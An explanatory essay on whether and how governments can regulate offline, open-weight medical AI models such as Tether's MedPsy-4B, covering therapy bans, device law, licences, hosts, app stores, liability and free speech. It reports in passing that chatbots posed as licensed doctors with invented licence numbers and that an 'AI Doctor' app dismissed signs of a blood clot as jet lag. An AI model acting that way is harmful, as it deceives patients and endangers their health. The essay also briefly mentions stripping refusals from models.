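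The laws that people call bans on AI therapy differ, and Illinois has one of the strictest. Since August 2025, nobody may offer therapy to the public there unless a licensed professional conducts it, and the state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with their clients. These limits would also apply to a therapist who ran a local model on a laptop.

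The Illinois ban probably applies to therapy from a model that runs offline. The law mentions therapy offered "through the use of Internet-based artificial intelligence", but only as one example of a forbidden way to offer it. A company that sold an offline "AI therapist" to people in Illinois would still be offering therapy without a licensed professional. However, the law exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, and a general-purpose model could easily qualify.

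Nevada focuses more on claims and purpose. An AI company may not suggest that its system can provide professional mental health care, or supply a system specifically programmed to provide it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $15,000. The rule would normally not cover a general-purpose model, even if many people in Nevada confided in it.

A larger group of states regulates companion chatbots, which are designed for continuing, personal conversations. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that these laws commonly require companies to disclose that the user is talking to AI, protect children and respond to signs of a crisis. They also restrict false claims about licensed professional services. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The laws bind the chatbot's provider,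 but it may be unclear who that is when someone downloads a bare model and runs it in an app of their choice.

### False licences and unlicensed advice

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars companies that develop or deploy AI systems from using titles, letters or phrases that falsely imply that a licensed healthcare professional of any kind is giving the advice. The ban covers both what the chatbot writes and how it is advertised. The boards that license doctors, nurses and other professionals enforce the law, and each use of a forbidden term counts as a separate violation. A local app called "Dr Back Pain, MD" would clearly violate the law, but an app that gave the same advice under an honest description would not.

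In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, over this kind of deception. A chatbot on the service had posed as a licensed doctor. Reporters then tried other services, and chatbots on five of them also gave false licence numbers. This happens because a language model asked to play a doctor tends to stay in character and can easily make up a licence number.

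A lawsuit against OpenAI goes further and alleges that the company gave unlicensed advice. A chatbot can answer medical questions usefully without falsely claiming to have a licence. But if a court decided that the advice itself counted as practising a profession, removing such claims wouldn't solve the company's problem.

Both defendants run their models as a service. The maker of a local app could face a similar claim if it wrote a doctor character and shipped it with the app. But a user can get much the same character by typing "you are an experienced cardiologist", and then no company has presented the model as a doctor. Licensing law generally leaves people free to treat themselves, so the user hasn't broken it unless they use the model to treat paying clients.

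Some of the state laws may not last. Martin and Peile note that President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 authorising the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws that it considers onerous. Companies can also argue that restrictions on what a chatbot writes violate the constitutional right to free speech.

### The European Union, the United Kingdom and China

The EU, much like the United States, defines a medical device by the purpose its manufacturer intends. The main evidence of that purpose is the manufacturer's labels, instructions and advertising. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs approval from an independent testing body before it goes on sale. Unlike the United States, the EU has no broad exemption for software that advises professionals. Each member state sets its own penalties.

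Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025), in *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, examined an app they considered a plain violation. Health Tracker: BP Monitor, from the Hong Kong company Z APPs, had an estimated 5 million downloads from Google's app store. Its "AI Doctor" was GPT-4 presented as a choice of cartoon specialists, and users spent credits to ask questions. A tester described shortness of breath and chest pain after a long flight, which are warning signs of a blood clot in the lung. Such a clot can kill within hours, but the app suggested jet lag and recommended rest and light exercise.

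Freyer and colleagues put the responsibility on whoever turns a general model into a medical product. Z APPs, unlike OpenAI, sold GPT-4 as a doctor, which made its app a medical device and Z APPs the manufacturer. A disclaimer on the opening screen made no difference, since the app then presented itself as a cardiologist. None of the 16 AI health products they listed was approved as a medical device in the EU or the United States. They also found no sign, as of January 2025, that regulators in either place had enforced the rules against such products.

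The same reasoning would apply to a local app, and the makers of local apps could find some support in the paper too. Freyer and colleagues recommend that developers consider running models on the user's own device, because patients' data then stays private. They see no conflict between running a model locally and regulating the company that sells it. (Gilbert holds share options in Ada Health, which makes a symptom checker and competes with unapproved apps, so the call for enforcement isn't entirely disinterested.)

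Under the EU's AI Act, an AI system that needs outside approval as a medical device also counts as high-risk, which brings duties on matters such as data quality and human oversight. Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The EU has postponed the duties, so they don't apply yet. The Act has no special rule for medical chatbots, and Freyer and colleagues thought its effect on them was still unclear. But the Act's duties for people who use AI systems clearly don't apply to personal, non-professional activity, such as using a model on your own phone to ask about your back.

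The United Kingdom still follows the older European approach. Its regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, said in 2023 that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims, but that a model developed or adapted for medical purposes probably is one. Selling a device that breaks the rules is a criminal offence punishable by a fine or prison. Fine-tuning is a way of adapting a model, so MedPsy seems more likely to count as a medical device than the Qwen3 model it is based on, although the two would give many of the same answers.

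China has a more direct rule. Its 2022 regulations on online medical care bar AI software from taking a doctor's place in treating patients and bar online clinics from using AI to generate prescriptions automatically. These regulations bind clinics and their doctors, so they don't apply to someone who downloads one of Alibaba's open-weight models and asks it which antibiotic to take.

The main American and European rules compare as follows.

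| Rule | Who must comply | What it forbids | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device law | Makers and sellers | Selling a device without the authorisation it needs | Seizure, court orders, up to three years in prison |
| Illinois therapy law | Anyone offering therapy, including licensed therapists | Therapy that no licensed person conducts | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada therapy law | AI companies | Claiming to provide, or building a system to provide, professional mental health care | Up to $15,000 per violation |
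| California AB 489 | Developers and deployers of AI | Implying that a licensed person gives the advice | Action by the licensing board, counted per use |
| EU device law | Manufacturers, importers and distributors | Selling an unapproved device | Set by each member state |
| UK device law | Manufacturers and suppliers | Selling a device that breaks the rules | A fine or prison |

### Protection or paternalism?

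People who want stricter rules argue first that users can't judge the product. Someone can tell that a phone is slow, but not that a model has missed a drug interaction. Even a serious mistake may never be noticed if the user gets worse and blames the illness. Martin and Peile add that people with little money have the strongest reason to believe a chatbot that tells them they don't need a doctor. They are also likely to be least able to afford treatment if the chatbot is wrong.

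Critics reply that adults already take such risks when they buy a medical textbook, search the web or ask a relative who used to be a nurse, since nobody has to approve that advice first. They argue that a government that blocks a chatbot's answer is protecting people from their own decisions, and that some of those people have no better source of advice.

Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, opposes treating general chatbots as medical devices, partly because companies are already making them safer. OpenAI consulted mental health professionals about how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress, and Anthropic works with ThroughLine, which provides crisis support. This argument is fair for cloud services but doesn't apply to local models, which run without the provider's safeguards.

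A better argument against strict enforcement is that the FDA hasn't authorised any generative AI devices, so patients who lost access to bad chatbots would have no approved ones to use instead. Freyer and colleagues want tougher action against unsafe apps, but they warn against rules so restrictive that no approved product ever appears. They suggest regulators could use enforcement discretion for low-risk products and create faster routes to approval for the rest.

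The charge of paternalism also fits some of these rules much better than others. It's hard to object on those grounds to California's ban on false credentials, because a person who thinks they are talking to a doctor hasn't agreed to take advice from a machine. Illinois goes much further by stopping companies from offering AI therapy even to adults who understand what it is and want it. A requirement to test a product before selling it falls in between, because it limits what people can buy but also gives them information they couldn't get for themselves.

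The argument from personal choice is weaker when the patient is someone other than the user. A parent who asks a local model how much paracetamol to give a feverish baby may understand and accept the risk, but the baby would receive any wrong dose.

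## Whom can a regulator reach?

The current rules apply to suppliers, so their effect on a local model depends on which suppliers a government can find and compel. A point of control is a party or step in a product's supply where a government can compel a change. For a cloud chatbot, the obvious point of control is the provider, which handles every question. MedPsy has no equivalent provider, so a government would have to deal separately with each party in its supply chain.

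### Alibaba and the base model

Alibaba could stop publishing the weights of its models, or train the models to refuse medical questions. American and European regulators would struggle to make it do either. Alibaba offers its Qwen3 models for general use, so medical device law doesn't obviously apply. And because Alibaba is a Chinese company, foreign regulators could put pressure on it mainly through its business abroad.

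A legislature could write a new law for general-purpose models, but it would burden lawful users considerably. The model that answers the warfarin question also translates letters and writes software, and if it refused all talk of drugs, it would be useless to a pharmacy student. Users might also remove the refusals. Lupoi's *MedClaria 4b v0.5* describes a model for psychiatric support built from an "abliterated" copy of Google's MedGemma, meaning a copy from which someone has stripped the tendency to refuse.

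Alibaba also can't take back what it has already released. Tether's *MedPsy-4B*, the model's description page, lists both MedPsy and the Qwen3 model it is built on under the open-source Apache 2.0 licence. The licence's copyright permission is permanent and irrevocable, so people who have the file may keep it, change it and share it. If every copy of Qwen3 disappeared, Tether could start again from Gemma 4, the model HelpMum chose for its assistant in Nigeria.

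### Medical clauses in model licences

Some developers attach conditions to their weights, which could in principle reduce what a regulator has to do. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits the unlicensed practice of medicine, and Meta has the same rule for Llama 3. Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* contains a similar clause, which Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* make binding on users of the earlier Gemma models. MedGemma has the strictest conditions, set out in Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024) and the accompanying *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024).

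| Model | Licence | Medical conditions | Can the developer withdraw permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, MedPsy and Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | None | No |
| Earlier Gemma models | Google's own terms | No unlicensed practice | Yes, after a breach |
| Llama 3 and Llama 4 | Meta's own terms | No unlicensed practice | Yes, after a breach |
| MedGemma | Google's health AI terms | No unlicensed practice or misleading claims of health expertise; distributors must seek a health regulator's approval "when applicable" | Yes, after a breach, or if a regulator might treat Google as the manufacturer of a medical device |

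The clauses on unlicensed practice hardly affect local use, because they forbid only what licensing law forbids already.

Google's conditions for MedGemma go further, but they mainly protect Google. The words "when applicable" leave a company's legal duties unchanged. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but it cannot switch off a file on a phone in flight mode. If Google ends the agreement, the user is supposed to delete every copy, and Google would have to trust that they had.

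Anyone who shares MedGemma, or a model derived from it, must also pass Google's conditions on to the next person. But Lupoi lists MedClaria, which derives from MedGemma, under Apache 2.0, so a person who relied on that label might never learn of them.

Google has stopped setting such conditions for its general-purpose models. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) presents the switch to Apache 2.0 as a benefit to developers, who can now build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service". By then people had downloaded Gemma models over 400 million times and made more than 100,000 variants, and Google could hardly have checked what each one was for.

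### Tether and its claims

Tether Data, S.A. de C.V., licenses MedPsy. Tether's *QVAC Workbench Terms of Service* (2025) lists the company's address as an office tower in San Salvador. Bloomberg's *Tether to Set Up Headquarters in El Salvador, Relocate Units* (2025) reported that the whole group was moving to El Salvador from the British Virgin Islands.

Tether is easier to accuse of breaking device law than anyone else in the chain, because it trained MedPsy on medical material and recommends it for medical questions. But Tether states that MedPsy is not a tool for mental health, therapy or crisis support, which should help it avoid the state bans on AI therapists.

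The FDA could send Tether a warning letter, as it does to other foreign companies, but enforcing it would be harder. The agency can normally stop a foreign device at the border, but a download doesn't pass through customs. A US court could order Tether to stop offering MedPsy to Americans if it found that Tether had aimed the product at them, but the order would have force only if Tether had money or business in the US to lose. Bloomberg reported that Tether had $137 billion in reserve assets, and a company with that much would probably comply rather than fight the US government over a free model. A hobbyist who released the same model under an invented name might never read the FDA's letter.

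State attorneys general have another route. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) describes how they use laws against deceptive marketing when AI companies overstate what their products can do. Tether's promise of "clinical-grade AI on smartphones" is the sort of claim they look for. Tether also acknowledges on the model's description page that nobody has done dedicated red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to provoke dangerous answers. An attorney general could ask Tether to reconcile those two statements without having to prove that MedPsy is a medical device.

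Tether could satisfy most such orders by rewriting its web pages, which would give the public a more accurate description without changing the model itself. A stronger order might make Tether withdraw MedPsy from American or European users, which would be some loss to researchers and to developers who want a small medical model to build on. Withdrawal could also make existing copies less safe, because Tether would have little reason to correct a model it no longer offered.

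The licence would let other people keep sharing those copies. Tether says it licenses MedPsy "for research and educational purposes", but the Apache licence contains no such limit. Tether's *Intelligence at the Edge, In a Single API*, which describes the company's software kit, tells developers that Apache 2.0 permits commercial use.

### Hugging Face and the copies

Hugging Face is based in the United States and has an office in Paris, so both American and European authorities can reach it. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host that learns it is storing illegal content must act quickly to remove it or risk becoming liable. Hosts have more protection in the United States, where Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally shields websites from liability for what their users upload, although it's unclear how that would apply to model weights. In practice, Hugging Face might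 well remove a model if a regulator simply asked.

A removal would stop most casual users, who look for a model on the best-known site and give up if it isn't there. The harm to everyone else would depend on how the regulator worded the order. An order that named MedPsy would affect few people, but one that covered all medical models would also take away the files that hospital researchers use to test whether such models are safe.

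Copies of MedPsy would remain. Irfanuruchi's conversion for Apple computers is also on Hugging Face, under a different account, and had ten downloads in a month. The host could find it easily because its name includes "MedPsy". A copy with another name would be harder to spot. Hosts can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, but compressing or converting the model changes the hash.

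Other sites are harder for a regulator to reach. Someone has put MedPsy's description page on cnb.cool, a code-hosting site where people log in with the Chinese app WeChat. Featherless AI's *MedPsy-4B* (2026) offers the model as an online service, which is easier to regulate because Featherless AI runs the model and a regulator could tell the company to stop.

Tether has also prepared for losing any one host, as it would if a regulator closed the MedPsy page on Hugging Face. Its software kit can load compatible models, including the compressed versions of MedPsy, from a file, a web address or another user's device. Tether describes the kit's built-in catalogue of models as fully peer-to-peer, so users' devices pass the files to one another without a central server. Tether says in its documentation that it aims for AI "without a central point of failure" or "arbitrary censorship".

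### Apps that make no medical claims

A government can act against an app marketed as a doctor if it can find the maker. General chat apps are a bigger problem because their makers don't need to mention medicine. For example, Irfanuruchi's page gives instructions for opening MedPsy in LM Studio, a general-purpose program for running models on a computer, and in several similar programs.

Tether distances itself from medical use in the terms for its own chat app, QVAC Workbench. Users download a model through the app and talk to it on their own device. The October 2025 terms forbid them to use the answers for medical or other important decisions about anyone, "including yourself". Deciding not to take ibuprofen because the app mentioned warfarin would seem to break this rule. Tether can't enforce the rule because it can't see the conversation, but the rule would help the company argue that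 it never intended the app for medical use.

In December 2025 Tether launched an app of its own, QVAC Health. HIT Consultant (2025) describes it as a wellness app that uses AI on the phone to combine data from watches, rings and food diaries. If Tether put MedPsy inside that app and invited people to ask about their symptoms, it could no longer say that another developer made the finished product.

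A new law could require every chat app to block medical questions, whatever its maker claimed. The filter would have to tell patients from nurses, dog owners and students revising for exams, and it would block some of those others while letting some patients through. Programmers could remove it, because llama.cpp and many other programs for running local models are open source. The filter would then mostly affect people who didn't know how to avoid it, although they might also be the people who most need protection.

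### What Apple and Google check

App stores are the strongest point of control for phones. Apple and Google review apps before publishing them, do business in almost every country and usually obey the local law. Both also have their own rules on health apps.

Apple's *App Review Guidelines* (2025) places the rule on medical apps under the heading "Physical Harm". According to ConductAtlas' *Apple App Store Review Guidelines* (2026), which tracks changes to the wording, Apple may look more closely at apps that could give inaccurate medical information or help to diagnose and treat patients. Apple rejects apps that take health measurements if it can't validate their accuracy.

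Since March 2026, Apple has required developers of health apps to declare whether their app is a regulated medical device in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Economic Area, according to MacRumors' *Apple Requires App Developers to Declare Regulated Medical Device Status* (2026). Apfelpatient, a German site about Apple products, reports that the requirement also covers apps whose developers report frequent medical content in the age-rating questionnaire. Developers of existing apps must make the declaration by early 2027. If they miss the deadline, they can't publish updates, but the old version apparently stays available.

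Google's rules cover more developers but require less of them. Everyone who publishes on Google Play must submit a health declaration, even if only to certify that their app has no health features. Under Google's *Health Content and Services* policy, an app with medical functions needs either proof of regulatory approval or a disclaimer. Since January 2026, Google has also put a "Medical Device" label on apps with EU certification, which helps users who know to look for it.

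Most of this doesn't stop a general chat app, because its developer can truthfully report that it has no health features and isn't a medical device. But Apple's reviewers sometimes look at what a chatbot writes. In *Repeated Guideline 1.4.1 Rejections*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, the maker of an AI chat app complained that Apple kept asking for "regulatory clearance" because the app gave medical advice. In another thread, *App Rejected for Diabetes Risk Assessment*, a developer reported that Apple had rejected a questionnaire despite its disclaimers and references to published research. These are the developers' own accounts, but they suggest that Apple can be stricter than the FDA, which leaves general chatbots alone.

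Such a review works only if the model comes with the app. A reviewer could type the warfarin question into every chat app and reject those that answered. But if an app opens any compatible model file, the user can load MedPsy after the app passes. To prevent this, Apple and Google would have to ban apps that let users choose a model, including Google's own AI Edge Gallery if it offered that choice. People who run local models for work or privacy would lose those apps too.

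The stores have also done poorly on much easier cases. Freyer and colleagues found Health Tracker, the app whose "AI Doctor" misdiagnosed signs of a blood clot as jet lag, among the 50 most popular free health and fitness apps on Google Play in the EU's five largest countries on several dates in 2023 and 2024. It had nearly 20,000 reviews and an average rating of 4.4 out of 5.

Even perfect enforcement by the app stores would leave gaps. Android users can install apps from other sources, EU law requires Apple to allow rival app stores on iPhones, and laptop users don't need an app store.

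### How would anyone find out?

Regulators usually discover an illegal medical product through advertising, a complaint, an injury report or a lawsuit. Advertising is the easiest of these to check. Freyer and colleagues found many of their 16 products by searching app stores for words such as "doctor" and "therapy" together with "AI" or "GPT". An official could repeat that search in an afternoon, but the search would miss a general chat app that someone uses for medical advice.

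A complaint about an offline conversation has to start with the user, who has no reason to complain if a wrong answer does no harm. If the user takes ibuprofen and is hospitalized with a bleeding stomach, the doctors will treat the bleeding and may never ask where the user got the advice. Device makers' duty to report injuries helps little, because the maker of a local app learns of an injury only if somebody reports it to them. A user who combined Irfanuruchi's file with somebody else's program might not know whom to contact.

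*Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes that regulators certify health chatbots by what they can do instead of how companies market them. It also proposes a system for reporting harm. Both proposals are designed mainly for models that a company runs on a platform, and the paper notes that open-weight models outside such platforms raise further problems.

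Their first proposal may suit local models better than that suggests. A regulator doesn't need Tether's permission to download MedPsy, ask it ten thousand questions about blood thinners and publish the results. It can therefore find out fairly cheaply whether a model is dangerous, and warn people if it is.

Doctors and poison centres are probably the best source of reports of injuries, because they see the patient whichever app was involved. They would have to ask about chatbots routinely, and patients would have to admit to following a chatbot's advice.

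### Searching and scanning phones

The authorities would have to search people's phones to observe the use of a local model directly, and the law makes this difficult. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search a phone, even after arresting its owner. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that police must normally get approval from a court or an independent authority before they try to read the data on a phone. A judge will want to know what offence the police suspect, and it is not an offence to ask MedPsy about a sore back.

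Apple or Google could instead add a feature to their phones' operating systems that detects forbidden model files and refuses to open them. Apple announced a similar check in 2021, planning to compare photos being uploaded from iPhones to its online storage with a list of known images of child abuse. Security researchers and civil liberties groups objected that governments could add other material to the list, and that phone owners would be unable to see what was on it. Apple dropped the plan in 2022.

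These objections are stronger for medical models, since people often run them locally for privacy. A scan reporting that a soldier had Bandara and colleagues' psychiatric app would reveal most of what the soldier wanted to hide.

Scanning phones for a model would also have technical limits. At the British border, officers can check a phone for known child abuse images in about 15 seconds, according to the UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The scan compares files with a police database and misses any image that isn't in it. A similar scan for MedPsy would miss a newly converted copy, just as a host's search would, because the copy wouldn't match the list. A scanner that looked for anything resembling a language model would find far more, including the models that phone makers now install.

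### Could a government ban possession?

The most forceful option would be to make possessing the model a crime. The United Kingdom has passed such a law for AI models that produce child abuse images. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026, but in July the official copy still showed the section on image generators as not yet in force.

Under section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it will be an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply anything "made or adapted" for creating such images. The definition includes programs, electronic information and services, so a file of weights clearly counts. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

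The section has several exceptions. People have a defence if they can prove that they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what the file was, or that they received it without asking for it and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. A host isn't guilty if it didn't know what a user had uploaded and removed it promptly after finding out. This gives hosts a strong reason to act on a warning but doesn't force them to inspect every file.

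The words "made or adapted" also protect general-purpose models, so possessing an ordinary image model won't be a crime just because someone could misuse it. According to the government's factsheet, the offence won't criminalise AI developers and is aimed at people who optimise models to create abuse images, for example by training them on existing ones.

A government could copy most of this wording for medical models, though the case for such a law is much weaker. The law would deter some people from keeping or sharing the files and give police the suspected offence they need for a warrant. Hosts and app stores would probably remove anything with "med" in its name.

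British law already forbids people to make or possess the images, so the new offence bans a tool whose output is illegal, whereas giving medical advice and treating yourself are both legal. The image models also harm children who have no say, and the factsheet describes a web page linking to models that imitated 128 named victims. A person who takes bad advice from MedPsy usually harms only themselves, although a parent who uses it to work out a baby's dose is a serious exception.

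The wording would also cover the wrong models. MedPsy is plainly "adapted" for medical advice, as is any other medical fine-tune, including those that researchers train to give safer answers. Qwen3 isn't, though it would also answer the warfarin question. People could avoid the offence by using the general model, which is worse at medicine. On Tether's medical exam questions, the Qwen3 model from which it built MedPsy-4B averaged 63.10 out of 100, about seven points below MedPsy. A law that also covered Qwen3 would criminalise many people who use such models for programming.

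Police would rarely find a medical model on someone's device. When they investigate someone for child abuse images, they often seize the suspect's devices and may find an illegal model in the search. Asking a model about back pain would not prompt a similar investigation. A possession offence for medical models would therefore fall mostly on people who came to police attention for some other reason, whether or not their models gave dangerous advice.

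### Who pays after an injury?

Unlike all these controls, liability doesn't require anyone to watch the conversation, because the injured person brings the evidence. If the app saved the chat, it may still be on the patient's phone, and the patient can choose to hand it over. It may be the only record of the advice, since the model could give a different answer if asked again.

In the United States, an injured user could sue for negligence or for a defective product. They would have to identify the company responsible, show that a different design or warning would have prevented the injury, and overcome the company's disclaimers. Tether's terms for QVAC Workbench send most disputes to private arbitration under the law of the British Virgin Islands and limit the company's liability to $100. Courts don't always enforce such terms, especially after a serious injury, but the terms could still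 discourage a lawyer from taking the case.

European claimants will soon be in a better position, because the EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on a server or on the user's own device. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants have to prove a defect, an injury and a link between the two, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume the defect or the link if the claimant shows that it is likely and the technology makes the case excessively difficult to prove. Makers can't exclude this liability by contract, so a $100 limit would have no effect.

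The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This protects volunteers such as Irfanuruchi, who presumably earns nothing from converting a file. Whether the exemption protects Tether is less clear. Tether charges nothing for MedPsy and collects no conversations from people who run it locally, but it is a large company that uses the model to promote its software platform. A court would have to decide whether that counts as commercial activity, and whether a model with published weights but only partly published training data is open source. Tether released MedPsy in May, so there could also be a dispute over whether the directive covers copies that people download after 9 December.

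A company that sells an app containing MedPsy is liable for defects in the whole product, including those in the free model, even if Tether is exempt. This gives app makers a good reason to test the model before they use it, and insurers a reason to ask whether they did. Such liability may be the most useful pressure that any government can apply to commercial local apps, because it doesn't depend on a regulator finding the apps first.

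The directive doesn't treat pure information, such as the text of an e-book, as a product, and an app maker might argue that a wrong answer about ibuprofen is also pure information. A claimant would reply that the defect is in the software that produced the answer. Courts haven't yet settled the point.

Compensation also depends on having someone to sue. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can sue the importer or the manufacturer's European representative, but a model that people download directly from abroad may have neither. If the patient with the bleeding stomach had used a volunteer's copy of MedPsy in a free program written by other volunteers, there might be nobody in Europe who was liable for the harm.

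## Does free-speech law allow such restrictions?

Even if an American regulator found the right company to act against, the First Amendment would limit the regulator's power to restrict speech. A pharmacist's warning not to take ibuprofen with warfarin is speech, but it's less clear whether the same warning is speech when a model on a phone produces it, or whether Tether and Hugging Face have a right to publish the model file.

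The answer also depends on how strong the government's reasons have to be. American courts use three main standards.

| Standard | What the government must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | The rule is reasonably related to a legitimate aim | The rule survives |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The rule serves an important interest and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary | Either side can win |
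| Strict scrutiny | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The rule falls |

Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to a content-based rule, meaning one that depends on what someone says. They are even more hostile to a viewpoint-based rule, which favours one opinion over another. A law that stopped chatbots from discussing vaccines would be content-based, while one that stopped them only from discouraging vaccination would be viewpoint-based.

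### Can a state restrict professional advice?

Some lower courts used to give professionals' advice less protection than other speech. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them run by opponents of abortion, to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held, by five votes to four, that this requirement was probably unconstitutional. It accepted weaker protection for professionals' speech only when a state makes them disclose plain facts about their services, or when it regulates conduct in a way that incidentally affects speech, for example by requiring a surgeon to explain the risks before operating.

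The U.S. Supreme Court went further in March 2026, in *Chiles v. Salazar*. A 2019 Colorado law barred counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allowed them to support a minor who was changing gender. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor who treats clients only by talking to them, challenged it. Colorado argued that therapy is medical treatment, and therefore conduct. The Court disagreed by eight votes to one, with Justice Neil Gorsuch writing that speech does not become conduct because a state calls it treatment. The law was also viewpoint-based, because it allowed counsellors to express only one side of a disputed question. The justices sent the case back to the lower courts, but *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado's ban* (Howe, 2026) notes that they strongly hinted the law would fail strict scrutiny.

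Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, argued that states have long set standards for medical care and shouldn't lose that power when the care consists of words. Her concern is reasonable, since bad advice can harm a patient as much as a bad prescription can.

*Chiles* doesn't strike down the bans on AI therapy in the seven states that Ruder lists. A law like Illinois's forbids companies from offering AI therapy regardless of the opinions the chatbot expresses, so it isn't viewpoint-based. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately that viewpoint-neutral rules on health care would be a harder case and might not need strict scrutiny. But *Chiles* rules out the states' simplest defence, that therapy isn't speech.

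States can still defend a restriction by showing that it belongs to a long tradition. Judge Hardiman (2026) accepted this defence from New Jersey in August, in *MacDonald v. President of the New Jersey State Board of Medical Examiners*. Two specialists from Boston and Pittsburgh wanted to advise patients in New Jersey by video without getting a licence there. Their lawyers argued that a follow-up call is speech and not treatment, as Pacific Legal Foundation's *Does the Constitution protect a cancer patient's right to call his doctor?* explains.

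Hardiman agreed that medical advice is speech and that the licensing law is content-based, but upheld the law because such laws have a long history. Henry VIII gave London's physicians a licensing charter in 1518, when physicians mostly talked and left manual work to others. Many American states repealed their early licensing laws in the nineteenth century, but by 1898 every state had one. The New Jersey law also passed intermediate scrutiny because the two doctors could get a licence by filling in forms and paying several hundred dollars.

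This reasoning would help a state that acted against an unlicensed "AI doctor". It would help less with AI therapy, because the tradition of licensing counsellors is much shorter. In *Chiles*, Gorsuch dated the first state bill to license them to 1976. New Jersey also offered the doctors an easy way to comply, whereas Illinois has no exam that a chatbot can take. Illinois could reply that states have only ever licensed people, and that a company can still offer therapy by hiring a licensed therapist.

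Other courts have reached different results. According to Reason's *Does the First Amendment protect the right to practice therapy* (2026), therapist Elizabeth Brokamp wanted to treat clients in other states by video. She lost in New York but won in a federal trial court in Washington, D.C., and the Washington case is now on appeal. In *Hines v. Pardue* (2024), a federal appeals court sided with a Texas vet who had advised pet owners by email without examining their animals. All of these cases involved human advisers.

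Hardiman also observed that people without a licence may join public debates about medicine, even if they can't diagnose individual patients. MedPsy has features of both activities, because Tether publishes the same file for everyone, as a textbook author does, but the phone uses it to answer a question about one person's back.

### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

The best-known ruling on this came from a lawsuit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. She sued the company, Character Technologies, for wrongful death and selling a defective product, among other claims. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds, comparing its chatbots to video game characters, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

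Judge Anne Conway refused in May 2025, writing that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage, which left the question open. According to Courthouse News, she said the company hadn't explained why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". The Free Speech Center reports that she also let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's output. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

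Free-speech groups think she was wrong. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her analysis cursory, and the group's brief argues that her analysis broke with a tradition of extending the First Amendment to new media. Character Technologies had cited earlier cases in which courts dismissed claims that a film, song or game had led a child to suicide, an argument that AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct* considers well supported by precedent. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, considers the alternative, in which the government could decide what answers an AI may give. That power is a serious worry with medical advice, because officials could use it to suppress information about abortion, vaccines or gender transition.

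The main counterargument is that nobody at the company chose the model's words or knew what they would be, whereas a game designer writes a character's lines. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a social media case, when she asked whether a company makes an expressive choice if it lets an AI decide which posts are hateful. Developers do influence the answers through training and background instructions, so their free-speech claim is stronger when a chatbot expresses views they deliberately gave it than when it makes up a dose.

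An older case, *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), suggests that marketing could also affect whether software is protected as speech. The seller of a currency-trading program told customers to follow its buy and sell signals without thinking. A federal appeals court held that the signals, sold in that way, worked like commands to a machine and didn't get the usual protection for speech. Someone who sold a dosing app with similar instructions could face the same argument. The argument would be harder to make against an app that explained the risks and left the decision to the user.

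Recent decisions have not settled the matter. In August, a judge ruled that personalised social media feeds for minors aren't speech but a "mirror" of the user's interests (Stanciuc, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, 2026). The comparison with chatbots is weak because a chatbot's answer, though it also responds to the user, contains new sentences. Minnesota has banned AI tools that make fake nude images of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. A trial judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because Elon Musk's company xAI had waited too long to sue (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). An appeals court then temporarily blocked it (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). OpenAI has also raised a free-speech defence in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, and the widow of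 one victim disputes that defence (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

### The user's right to read the answer

Running a model locally shifts the free-speech question from the developer's rights toward the user's. Tether takes no part in the user's conversation with the model. As a foreign company, it also may not have First Amendment rights to assert, since the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have none. Alibaba would have the same difficulty.

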